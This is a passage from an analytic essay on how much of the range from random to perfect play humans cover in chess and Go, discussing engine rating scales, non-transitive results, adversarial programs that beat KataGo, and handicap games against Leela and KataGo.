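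Some engines' ratings differ even more between pools. A contributor to *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* reported that the engine Zahak was rated about 2400 on Lichess and 3270 by the CCRL. In the same thread, Kaufman found that a much weaker engine, Safrad, was rated 1009 on the CCRL's blitz list but had a stated Lichess rating of 2050. The two engines are 2,261 points apart on the CCRL's lists and only about 350 apart on Lichess. Kaufman doubted Safrad's stated rating, and stated ratings do need checking. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), AI coding agents wrote 34 chess engines and overestimated their ratings by 200 to 1,100 points. The agents had played too few test games, at time limits that were too short.

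Ratings also depend on how they are calculated. In another TalkChess thread, *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman estimated that two engine lists differ by 200 to 250 points for most engines of about strong amateur level, because the lists use different programs to convert game results into ratings.

### How engine lists were tied to human ratings

In the 1980s, chess computers were weak enough to play competitive games against ordinary club players. The Swedish Computer Chess Association (SSDF) started its rating list then and adjusted it to match human ratings. In one 1985 revision, it lowered the whole list by 49 points, according to a history quoted in the thread *Real engine ELO*. Stefan Pohl, an engine tester, recalled in the same thread that the association later lowered the list by another 100 points, possibly twice, because the computers' ratings kept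 drifting upward.

Direct comparisons between top players and engines became rare once engines were clearly stronger. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the last major matches between champions and engines took place in 2006. The CCRL, founded in 2005, uses only games between engines. Comparing the best engines with the best people therefore depends on old games and a long chain of engine ratings, and any stretching of the scale builds up along that chain.

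Ratings linked to human play can differ considerably from the CCRL's computer ratings. *CCRL scaling versus human player* compares ratings for the Mephisto Roma, an old chess computer, which is rated 2075 on a list linked to human play and about 1575 on the CCRL's. The difference between the two lists varies along the rating scale.

A new match would not easily settle the matter. At a gap of 700 points, the weaker side scores about 1.7%, so even 100 games with no draws would leave a standard error of about 130 points in the estimated gap. The error would be somewhat smaller if many of the weaker player's points came from draws. Few grandmasters would want to play such a match.

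An engine's rating also applies only to the hardware and time limit used to measure it. The CCRL's slow list allows 15 minutes for every 40 moves on a standard processor, while top players' most important games last several hours. Faster hardware now adds few points, so the choice of computer matters less than the uncertainty in the scale. The time limit has a larger effect on people. Regan estimates that fast play lowers the quality of their moves by the equivalent of more than 600 rating points, so the gap between people and engines is probably much wider in blitz than in slow games.

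### The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen

Bilalić and colleagues compared Carlsen's rating of 2851 with Stockfish 16's rating of just over 3550 and found a gap of 700 points. They wrote that Carlsen would have to play about 1,000 games to have a chance of winning one. Under the Elo formula, he would score one point about every 57 games, though most of his points would probably come from draws.

Newer versions of Stockfish have ratings from about 3,650 on slow lists to 3,800 on fast ones. Subtracting Carlsen's peak of 2,882 gives a gap of 768 to 918 points. This assumes that a rating near Carlsen's represents the same strength on the engine lists as on the human list, which nobody has established. The same program's ratings can differ by 200 points or more between two engine lists, so an allowance of 200 points either way is reasonable.

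| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish on engine lists | 3,650 | 3,725 | 3,800 |
| After subtracting Carlsen's 2882 | 768 | 843 | 918 |
| With 200 points' allowance for the zero point | 568 | 843 | 1,118 |

The engine lists may also overstate rating differences. Applying the Computer Chess Index's conversion to the whole gap would divide the middle figure by 1.8225, reducing it to 463 points. This is a severe test, because the conversion comes from online games and may not hold for the strongest engines. Applying it to the lowest figure in the table would give only 312 points, but this requires both errors to be large and in the same direction.

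A reasonable range for the gap is therefore 450 to 1,100 points, with about 800 as a working figure. That is slightly below the middle of the table because stretching can only reduce the gap. Carlsen's expected score would be about 7% at the low end, 1% at 800 points and 0.2% at the high end. The limits are judgements about possible errors in the scale, so more games between engines would not narrow the range. Games in which the engine gives a grandmaster a head start could narrow it, because both sides would then score often enough to compare.

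## Testing whether skill forms a single ladder

The 800-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is a sum of smaller gaps along a chain of players, as are most estimates of the random player's rating. Adding gaps this way assumes that skill is transitive and additive. Transitivity means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Additivity also requires the gap from A to C to equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

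### A clear order with the wrong distances

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three-player games in which the first assumption holds and the second fails. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Game | Winner's expected score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ann against Bob | 54% | 30 |
| Bob against Carla | 95% | 510 |
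| Ann against Carla | 54% | 30 |

Ann beats both Bob and Carla, and Bob beats Carla, so the order is clear. But adding Ann's lead over Bob to Bob's lead over Carla puts Ann 540 points above Carla, while the games between Ann and Carla put her only 30 points above. Ann might take no risks, and so beat everyone only narrowly.

Elo ratings get even the order wrong here. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings settle where each player's predicted total score matches the actual total. If every pair plays equally often, Bob scores the most because he beats Carla so heavily, and his rating settles about 80 points above Ann's.

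Measuring the range of human skill requires rating gaps to add up, because champions and beginners rarely play each other and can be compared only through a chain of players in between. If each gap in the chain is slightly overestimated, the players are still ranked correctly but the total range comes out too large. Rating gaps did not add up in Blass's matches, where two engines with nearly equal ratings finished at very different distances from the random player.

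### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi's group showed how to separate what ratings can explain from what they cannot. Let g(i, j) be the measured gap between players i and j, meaning the log-odds of their results in rating points. The gaps for all pairs form a square table, or matrix, in which g(j, i) = −g(i, j). Elo ratings can reproduce every result exactly only if the gaps around every trio cancel:

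g(i, j) + g(j, k) + g(k, i) = 0

When they do not cancel, each player's rating r is the average of that player's row, counting a zero for the player against itself. Whatever the ratings leave over is the cyclic part:

cyclic part of g(i, j) = g(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))

For the trio above, the averages are 20 for Ann, 160 for Bob and −180 for Carla.

| Pair | Measured gap | Explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
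|---|---|---|---|
| Ann over Bob | 30 | −140 | 170 |
| Bob over Carla | 510 | 340 | 170 |
| Carla over Ann | −30 | −200 | 170 |

The averages put Bob 140 points above Ann, compared with 80 in the ordinary Elo fit, because they average log-odds instead of matching scores. The two methods agree when results are additive. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so the cyclic part has a definite size, which here is a third of the total. The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because this part can be large even when there is no cycle, as in this trio.

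Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 75%, then each win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points.

| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 191 | −191 | 0 |
| B | −191 | 0 | 191 | 0 |
| C | 191 | −191 | 0 | 0 |

All three ratings are equal, so the formula predicts 50% in every game, but no game is actually even. The rating gaps implied by the results, added from A to B, B to C and C back to A, total 573 points, which would make A 573 points stronger than itself.

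Ratings in such a game also depend on who enters. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player can gain rating points when copies of an opponent it usually beats join the pool. With ten copies of B in the table instead of one, the averages become 143 for A, 0 for each B and −143 for C. A is now rated 286 points above C, although C still beats A in three-quarters of their games.

The group found a real cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a network for estimating winning chances won 70% of its games against a version with a network for suggesting moves. The move-suggesting version won every game against Zen, an older program, but Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

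To deal with this, the group gave each player two extra numbers, a and b, and changed the predicted gap to

r(i) − r(j) + a(i) × b(j) − b(i) × a(j)

This predicted all three winners and reduced the overall error across eight Go programs from 0.85 to 0.35 on the group's measure. More pairs of numbers can describe more complicated cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops the separate rating and assumes only that a few numbers per player are enough to approximate the whole table.

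### The spinning-top hypothesis

Cycles would matter less for the human share if they were rare near the ends of the range. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that this is true of most games people enjoy. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling. The top is wide in the middle because players of middling skill have many styles that counter one another. It narrows upward because few styles hold up against the best play, and downward because few ways of playing lose to everybody.

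To test this, the group built about 1,000 artificial players for each of several games. They varied how deeply the programs searched, gave them different random seeds and included some that tried to lose. They worked out the results of all the pairings, then sorted the players by a method called Nash clustering. This finds a mixture of players that no single player can beat on average, puts its members in the top cluster, removes them and repeats with the rest. Each cluster has one member if every result follows a strict order, while rock, paper and scissors would all share a cluster because each beats one of the others and loses to the other.

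In noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and other ordinary games, the largest clusters were among players of middling strength. The same pattern appeared among players from the training of AlphaStar, a program for the computer game StarCraft II. In Blotto, a game-theory exercise in which players secretly divide troops among battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing as the players got stronger.

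Cluster size is measured in players, not rating points, so it cannot be used to correct a rating gap. It also depends on which players the researchers create. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but those strategies use a prearranged table to decide who wins, like the serial-number programs. Even in noughts and crosses, it is possible to create 47 such players with any pattern of wins and losses among them. No human plays this way, so the length of these cycles does not show how often human results form a cycle.

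### Tests on human games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human chess. They collected over a billion games from Lichess and another chess server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one player, and scored each band against another by its average result over games with both colours. They measured cycling by Nash clustering and by counting rock-paper-scissors trios.

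Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players are also rated in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the variety of opposing styles is one reason people get stuck there.

The method makes that conclusion doubtful. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the score the Elo formula predicts, and these predicted scores can never form a cycle among themselves. Games are scarcest at very high and very low ratings, so these predictions alone could make cycles look rare at both ends.

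Chance can also create cycles among neighbouring bands. If two bands are 20 points apart and play 100 games without draws, the weaker one wins more games than it loses over a quarter of the time. Among three equally strong players, a quarter of the possible patterns of winners form a cycle. Averaging whole bands also hides the individual styles that could produce real cycles. The study is therefore weak evidence about where cycles are common among people, despite its large database.

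*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from the website PlayOK. Cycling again peaked at middling ratings. With so few games, the Elo formula must have filled in even more of the table, so this adds little to the chess result.

The paper also reports a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program saved during training. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% and the third beat the first 63%. (The text names the wrong winner for the last pairing, evidently by mistake.) Each pair played at least 100 games. At 100 games, a score of 54% could easily be luck, so the cycle itself is uncertain. But if the rating gaps were additive, they would sum to zero around the loop. They sum to 205 Elo points, with a standard error of about 62, so the results are probably not additive,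 unless the researchers picked this trio from many others.

### A rating with two numbers

Bertrand's group tested chess with individual players instead of rating bands. Their rating system gives each player a strength u and a consistency v, and predicts a gap of

v(i) × v(j) × (u(i) − u(j))

A player with high consistency more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If two players are 200 points apart in strength and both have a consistency of 1, the stronger one scores 76%, as under Elo. With a consistency of 1.5 each, the score rises to 93%, and with 0.5 each it falls to 57%. As long as every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so the results are transitive. A fit that requires both positive and negative consistencies indicates a cycle.

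The group used 4.7 million Lichess games from 2019 and 2020, in which players rated at least 2400 met opponents rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, every player's consistency was positive. StarCraft II results looked less transitive, even when the group required more than 200 games per pair.

This test gives better evidence about human chess than the one on rating bands, because it follows individual players and leaves missing results blank. It also suggests that some apparent cycles are noise, since the results became fully transitive only with enough games per pair. But the players were all strong, and pairs who meet 80 times online are probably close in strength, so the test provides little evidence about whether skill gaps add up all the way from a beginner to a champion.

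The extra number helps most when a game contains cycles. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in several datasets and used each system to predict them. In an artificial game halfway between pure Elo and pure cycling, Elo's average squared error was 0.036. Using one pair of numbers per player lowered it only to 0.034, but using two pairs lowered it to 0.0025.

Better predictions do not make the two-number rating suitable for measuring the human share. These two sets of values both reproduce the results of Ann, Bob and Carla exactly:

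| Player | Strength, first fit | Consistency, first fit | Strength, second fit | Consistency, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 510 | 0.06 | 255 | 0.12 |
| Bob | 255 | 2 | 170 | 3 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The distance from Carla to Bob is half the distance from Carla to Ann in the first fit and two-thirds in the second. Results alone are not enough to choose between the fits, so a fraction of the range has no fixed value without a further convention. Elo avoids this ambiguity by assuming additivity.

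Ratings can even put players in the wrong order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a transitive four-player game in which both Elo and the two-number system rank the third-best player above the second-best. The paper's method, which transforms the results before fitting ratings, recovers the right order. For estimating the share of the range that humans cover, the distances between players matter more than their order.

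### Weak programs that beat KataGo

The spinning-top picture implies that cycles should be rare among the strongest players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception. The researchers trained a program only on games against the Go program KataGo, and it learned to exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

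The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it searches). The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it lost to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo would beat every time, so the three can't be ranked in a single order by who beats whom.

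People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players used similar methods to beat several more leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though KataGo was searching very little. But after further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

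In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a design first developed for images.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
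|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

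Defending against a known attack was easy, but each defence failed against a new attack. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. More search helped, as the fifth row shows. An expert could also repeat several of the newer attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes these weaknesses, since a program trained this way mostly plays against copies of itself and rarely encounters unfamiliar strategies.

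Training against more varied opponents may reduce the problem. Li and colleagues trained their xiangqi program against a changing group of its earlier versions. A program trained to exploit it still won 8% of games, compared with 26% against a standard self-play program.

Wang and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with the spinning-top prediction. This is probably because the 2020 study sampled programs that searched for good moves in general, none of which had trained to beat one particular opponent. The clusters also depend on which players are included. If the only players were KataGo, the attacker and an amateur, Nash clustering would put all three in the top cluster.

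KataGo's rating measures how well it does against opponents who play normally, and by that measure it is still far above any human. Converting the expert's wins directly into ratings would instead put a human at least 380 points above KataGo, making the superhuman margin in Go negative. A perfect player has no weakness like the one the expert exploited, so perfect play can still mark the upper end of the range.

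Using an engine as a stand-in for perfect play is less safe. Regan's estimate that perfect chess is at most 191 points above Stockfish assumes that Stockfish would score 25% against every possible opponent. The Go engine KataGo scored under 3% against a program that amateurs can beat. Neither group attacked chess engines, so Stockfish may well be less vulnerable, but its strength in ordinary games doesn't prove that.

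### How to test a dataset

A good test has to separate real cycles from chance and check long distances as well as short ones:

1. Use individual players, not rating bands, and leave pairs who never met blank.
2. Add up the three gaps around each trio. For evenly matched players without draws, the standard error of the sum is about 602/√n points, where n is the number of games per pair. This is 67 points for 80 games and 19 for 1,000.
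3. Simulate the same schedule of games many times, using the fitted Elo ratings as the truth. Only cycles beyond the number in the simulations are evidence against Elo.
4. Hide a fifth of the pairs and check whether a model with extra numbers predicts their results better than Elo does.
5. Measure one long gap through several different chains, such as chains of people, search-limited engines and engines that play some random moves.

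The fifth step matters most for estimating the share of the range that humans cover. A dataset can pass the other steps because it contains only close games, and still give the wrong distance from a beginner to a champion.

### How much to widen the human share

If uneven stretching multiplies the human band by a factor f relative to the rest of the range, a measured share s becomes

s × f / (s × f + 1 − s)

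For the invented line in which people cover 40% of the range, the effect is moderate:

| Factor f | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 35% |
| 1.00 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 45% |
| 1.50 | 50% |

Cycles alone justify only a small correction. They mostly affect players of similar strength, and a 100-point distortion is 5% of a 2,000-point band.

Failures of additivity can be larger. Before FIDE's 2024 correction, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%. That score implies a real gap of only 131 points, so the published gaps were about 50% too wide. If the correction worked as well as it did in Sonas's simulation, the published gaps are still nearly 20% too wide.

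It therefore seems reasonable to allow the human band a factor of 1.25 either way (f from 0.8 to 1.25), though this is a judgement. A share of 40% then becomes a range of 35% to 45%. The parts outside the human band need no further allowance, because the ranges given for the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish and for the random player's rating already allow for stretching.

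## Measuring the gap with handicaps

A handicap can help measure a gap that is too wide for even games to measure, such as the roughly 800 rating points between Carlsen and Stockfish. The stronger side starts at a disadvantage, such as a missing piece, and the organisers adjust it until both sides score 50%. The handicap needed to reach that score measures the gap.

A handicap worth h rating points cuts the stronger side's lead from D to D − h, so the expected score reaches 50% when h equals D. Scores near 50% also give the most precise estimate of the remaining gap for a given number of games. In a match without draws, 100 games at an expected score of 50% measure that gap with a standard error of 35 points. If the gap is 800 points, the weaker side's expected score is 1%, and the same precision takes about 2,500 games.

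The handicap is measured in pieces or stones, though, and converting it into rating points is a separate step because its value depends on who is playing. An extra rook matters less to beginners, who often lose a rook by accident, than to grandmasters, who rarely do.

### Leela's games without a piece

Most of the evidence in chess comes from versions of Leela Chess Zero that start without one or more pieces. They had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025. Most of these were casual, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test in November 2025. Nineteen players competed for prize money at a chess club. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

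Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. This 71% score corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points. Its opponents averaged 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321, with a standard error of about 57 points. The true figure may be higher, because 12 of the 17 opponents were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often underrated.

Winning with the extra rook required very accurate play. Nobody won with accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%.

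Against opponents rated 2150 or more, Leela's performance rose to 2417. Part of the rise could be chance, since there were only 17 such games. Leela is also set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when it is doing badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

The Leela team estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. The knight estimate is based on much less evidence. In Jerusalem, Leela played only two games without a knight and won both, one of them against the strongest entrant, who was rated 2463.

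People did much worse in blitz. The table compares the Jerusalem games with games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again with Leela missing a rook.

| Human's time | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |

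The difference is almost 600 points. The Leela team puts the usual gap between slow chess and blitz at about 500 points and suggests that a handicap widens it. The two results have a combined standard error of over 70 points, so the extra 100 could easily be due to chance.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a larger handicap. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. The Leela team offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games. Each side started with three minutes and no extra time per move, or with one of two similar limits. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, so the team allowed an extra second per move.

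Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games against Leela at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25. Leela started these games in what the team calls a "resignable position" and still performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale.

### Why Stockfish does worse at a handicap

A person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against the special versions of Leela when they start without a queen. This result undermines the idea that a large enough material lead defeats any amount of skill. Some people had drawn that conclusion from earlier experiments, in which ordinary players often beat Stockfish after starting with an extra queen.

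Stockfish chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a person. Every move in a lost position also counts as perfect under the definition used here, because none can worsen the result. Recovering from a large handicap therefore takes exploitative play, which targets the opponent's likely mistakes.

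In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), who works on the Leela project, explains that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Keeping pieces on the board also gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes. In the team's tests against programs trained on human games, the special versions of Leela did far better at a handicap than any normal engine. Kaufman expects their advantage to be smaller against traditional engines.

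Much of this skill probably comes from training. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the Lichess games, Leela's handicap networks train against other networks that imitate human moves. They can therefore learn which positions people misplay. The search during a game does not use the imitating networks. Until recently, the commenter says, the handicap networks played worse when they searched more than about 1,000 simulated lines, because the search found how to refute their best tricks. The developers then added a setting that makes the search assume weaker replies.

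The old experiments thus measured how well Stockfish performs a task it was not built for. They could not show how large a handicap a better-prepared program could give. The newer games cannot show this either, because Leela is still improving at the task. But the handicap Leela can give has limits. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat it after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

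### From pieces to rating points

Kaufman's project also estimates the relative sizes of the handicaps. If removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, removing a knight counts as 3, a rook as 4 or slightly more, and a queen as 8. Going from a knight to a rook handicap therefore adds about one pawn and lowers the break-even rating in slow games from 2600 to 2400.

Two blitz matches by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura give a similar figure. He lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight, which puts him 338 points behind, and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook, which puts him 130 behind. The difference between the two handicaps is therefore 208 points. The agreement is partly luck, because the matches were short, and in the rook match Nakamura moved first in more than half of the games and Leela ran on faster hardware.

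If every pawn's worth of handicap were worth 200 points, Leela with all its pieces would break even at a rating of

2600 + 3 × 200 = 3200

in slow games. That is only about 320 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882. The same calculation for blitz, starting from the performance of 2909 without a rook, gives about 3,700, or some 830 points above a player rated 2882.

The figure for slow games is below the 450 to 1,100 points that rating lists suggest for the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. It is probably too low, because a pawn is likely worth more rating points between stronger players, whose other mistakes are smaller, and because Leela was moving quickly on a shared graphics card. At 300 points per pawn, the gap would be about 620 points.

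The handicap games therefore suggest a gap in the lower half of the range for slow chess, and one near the working figure of 800 for blitz. They cannot replace that figure, because most of the estimated gap comes from applying the value of one pawn to three more pawns. A long, slow match in which a top grandmaster starts with one extra pawn would be a better test.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

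Handicaps are a normal part of Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. Black moves first, so White receives about 7 points in compensation. In a handicap game, Black places extra stones before White's first move, and White gets almost no compensation.

A "two-stone" handicap is smaller than its name suggests. Black places two stones instead of one, which is one extra stone, and keeps the benefit of moving first, which is worth half a stone. The real head start is about one and a half stones. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the blogger Frank Lantz, puts this at about 18.5 points and a full stone at about 14. (The two figures don't quite match, since 18.5 points for one and a half stones implies about 12 or 13 per stone.)

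In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap in a three-game match against KataGo. He resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), then won the next two.

| Game | Result | Shin's lead at the start | Points lost during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 18.5 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 18.5 | 14 |
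| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 18.5 | 7 |

Shin had five hours of thinking time per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The only source that describes the hardware, four RTX 3090 graphics cards, is DoNews' AI-written notice *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. KataGo also ran without its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively when it starts behind.

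The result surprised most observers. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites reports that experts had thought even one win would be a success. Their doubts were reasonable, since FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who take two stones, according to Morse. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, also describes losing with two stones. He could barely win even when the program had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time.

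Three games are too few to locate the break-even point. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin almost certainly had better chances than a typical professional has against FineArt. But his result is compatible with anywhere from about a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each game.

The points provide a little more information than the wins. Shin lost only 7 points in the third game, about the same as White's compensation in an even game. Morse doubts the literal implication, that Shin could play KataGo on level terms if he moved first and gave no compensation, and calls it absurd. Shin also gave up some points deliberately, because a player who is far ahead can trade them for a simpler position and still win.

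### How far perfect Go is above the best professional

An old saying among Go players was that a top professional would need three stones against God. The forum thread Sorin (2019), *3 stones handicap against AI*, discussed Shin's reported opinion that top professionals would never need four stones against a program. If perfect play is only three stones above the best humans, no ordinary improvement in programs could make a fourth stone necessary.

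A post signed Brian on a computer Go mailing list tried to calculate the gap between title holders and perfect play. Brian assumed that Black wins with perfect play when the compensation is 6.5 points. If both players made errors on only 1% of their moves, Black would win about 63% of games. Black won only about 53% of games between title holders, and Brian estimated that they must have made errors on about 9% of moves, or a dozen per player in a game. At two points each, a dozen errors lose 24 points. Brian counted 6 points as one stone and concluded that a perfect player was about four stones better than the title holders.

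The result depends heavily on how many points a stone is worth. With Morse's figure of 14 points per stone, the same 24 points come to only 1.7 stones. The figure of two points lost per error is also an assumption, so this method cannot rule out a gap of three or four stones.

Another way to estimate Shin's distance from perfect play is to add his distance from KataGo to KataGo's distance from perfect play. Morse is fairly confident that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, and thinks the gap may be only 7 or 8 points. He thinks so because the best programs can barely beat one another, and most of KataGo's losses when it plays itself are small fractions of a point.

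This evidence is weaker than it looks, because programs with similar training may make the same mistakes, and the best awari programs also seemed almost perfect until researchers solved the game. Morse's estimate also excludes opponents that exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses, as the programs trained to attack it do.

If Shin and KataGo were about evenly matched at two stones, the gap under the match conditions was one and a half stones. In fast games, where professionals usually lose with two stones, the gap may be about two and a half. Adding another half to one stone for KataGo's own errors puts perfect play two to three and a half stones above the best professional. The gap could be four stones if the programs share many mistakes.

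### The human share in Go

Amateur Go ranks give the gap between two players in handicap stones, because each rank is meant to equal one stone. The ranks run from about 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. A player who has practised a little may be about 20 kyu, which is 20 stones below 1 dan. A top professional is roughly eight stones above 1 dan.

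A game with a 28-stone handicap would be meaningless, so this total is a sum of smaller gaps, like the chains of ratings in chess. If perfect play is three stones above the best professional, people would cover 28 of the 31 stones from beginner to perfect play, or about 90%. Counting from 30 kyu would raise this to 93%.

The fraction changes a great deal in rating points, because a stone decides far more games between strong players than between weak ones. The European Go Federation's rating formula allows for this. Its ratings r rise by 100 per rank, with 20 kyu at 100 and 1 dan at 2100, and an ordinary Elo gap between two players follows from

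gap = 1,216 × ln((3300 − r₁) / (3300 − r₂))

where r₂ is the stronger player's rating. Placing a top professional at about 2940 gives these values:

| Starting level | Value of the next stone in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 39 |
| 10 kyu | 57 |
| 1 dan | 106 |
| 7 dan | 222 |
| Top professional | 396 |

A handicap stone is worth about ten times as many Elo points at top professional level as at 20 kyu. The 28 stones between those levels add up to about 2,660 Elo points, and the last eight account for more than half of that.

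Handicap stones are worth the most rating points above the best professional, but the formula is least reliable there. It makes each stone worth more than the one before, and a stone's value becomes infinite at a rating of 3300, 3.6 stones above the professional. That limit comes from the chosen curve, since no human results exist at that level. The table therefore also includes a simpler version in which every stone above the professional is worth 400 points.

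| Stones from top professional to perfect play | Human part, counted in stones | In Elo, 400 points per stone | In Elo, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 77% | 73% |
| 3 | 90% | 69% | 55% |
| 4 | 88% | 62% | no finite value |

These figures cover only the distance from a beginner to perfect play. Calculating the human share also requires the distance from random play to a beginner, which nobody seems to have measured for Go. In chess it is roughly 600 to 1,300 points. It is probably larger in Go, since games last longer and the range in Hex grew with board size.

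If random play is 1,000 to 2,000 points below 20 kyu, and perfect play is three stones above the best professional at 400 points each, the human share is

2,660 / (2,660 + 1,200 + 1,000) = 55%

at best and 45% at worst. Allowing for two stones instead of three, or for the steeper formula, widens this to about 40–60%. People therefore seem to cover around half of the full range in Go. This is far less than the 90% that counting stones suggests, and much of the uncertainty is now at the bottom of the scale.

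### How the conditions change the result

Thinking time has the largest measured effect. At a rook handicap, it changed the human side's level by almost 600 points, or about three pawns at 200 points each. The effect is hard to separate from others in Go, but Shin had hours to think, while professionals playing FineArt usually have a minute per move. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026) describes the time advantage as part of the handicap, which was meant to combine with the two stones to give both sides roughly equal chances. The match therefore cannot show what two stones are worth by themselves.

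Even one extra second per move can matter. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance was more than 100 points higher in three-minute games than in games that added a second per move. Beating Leela took over 70 moves on average, so the extra time came to more than a minute. Some of the players' improvement in the slower games probably came from practice, though, because most had tried the faster games first.

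Players' motivation in casual games makes Leela look stronger. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. Players also copy Leela's quick pace, and they may resign early because another unrated game is always available. A single user played more than a thousand games, which can also distort the averages. The Jerusalem tournament avoided most of these problems with prizes and a fixed schedule.

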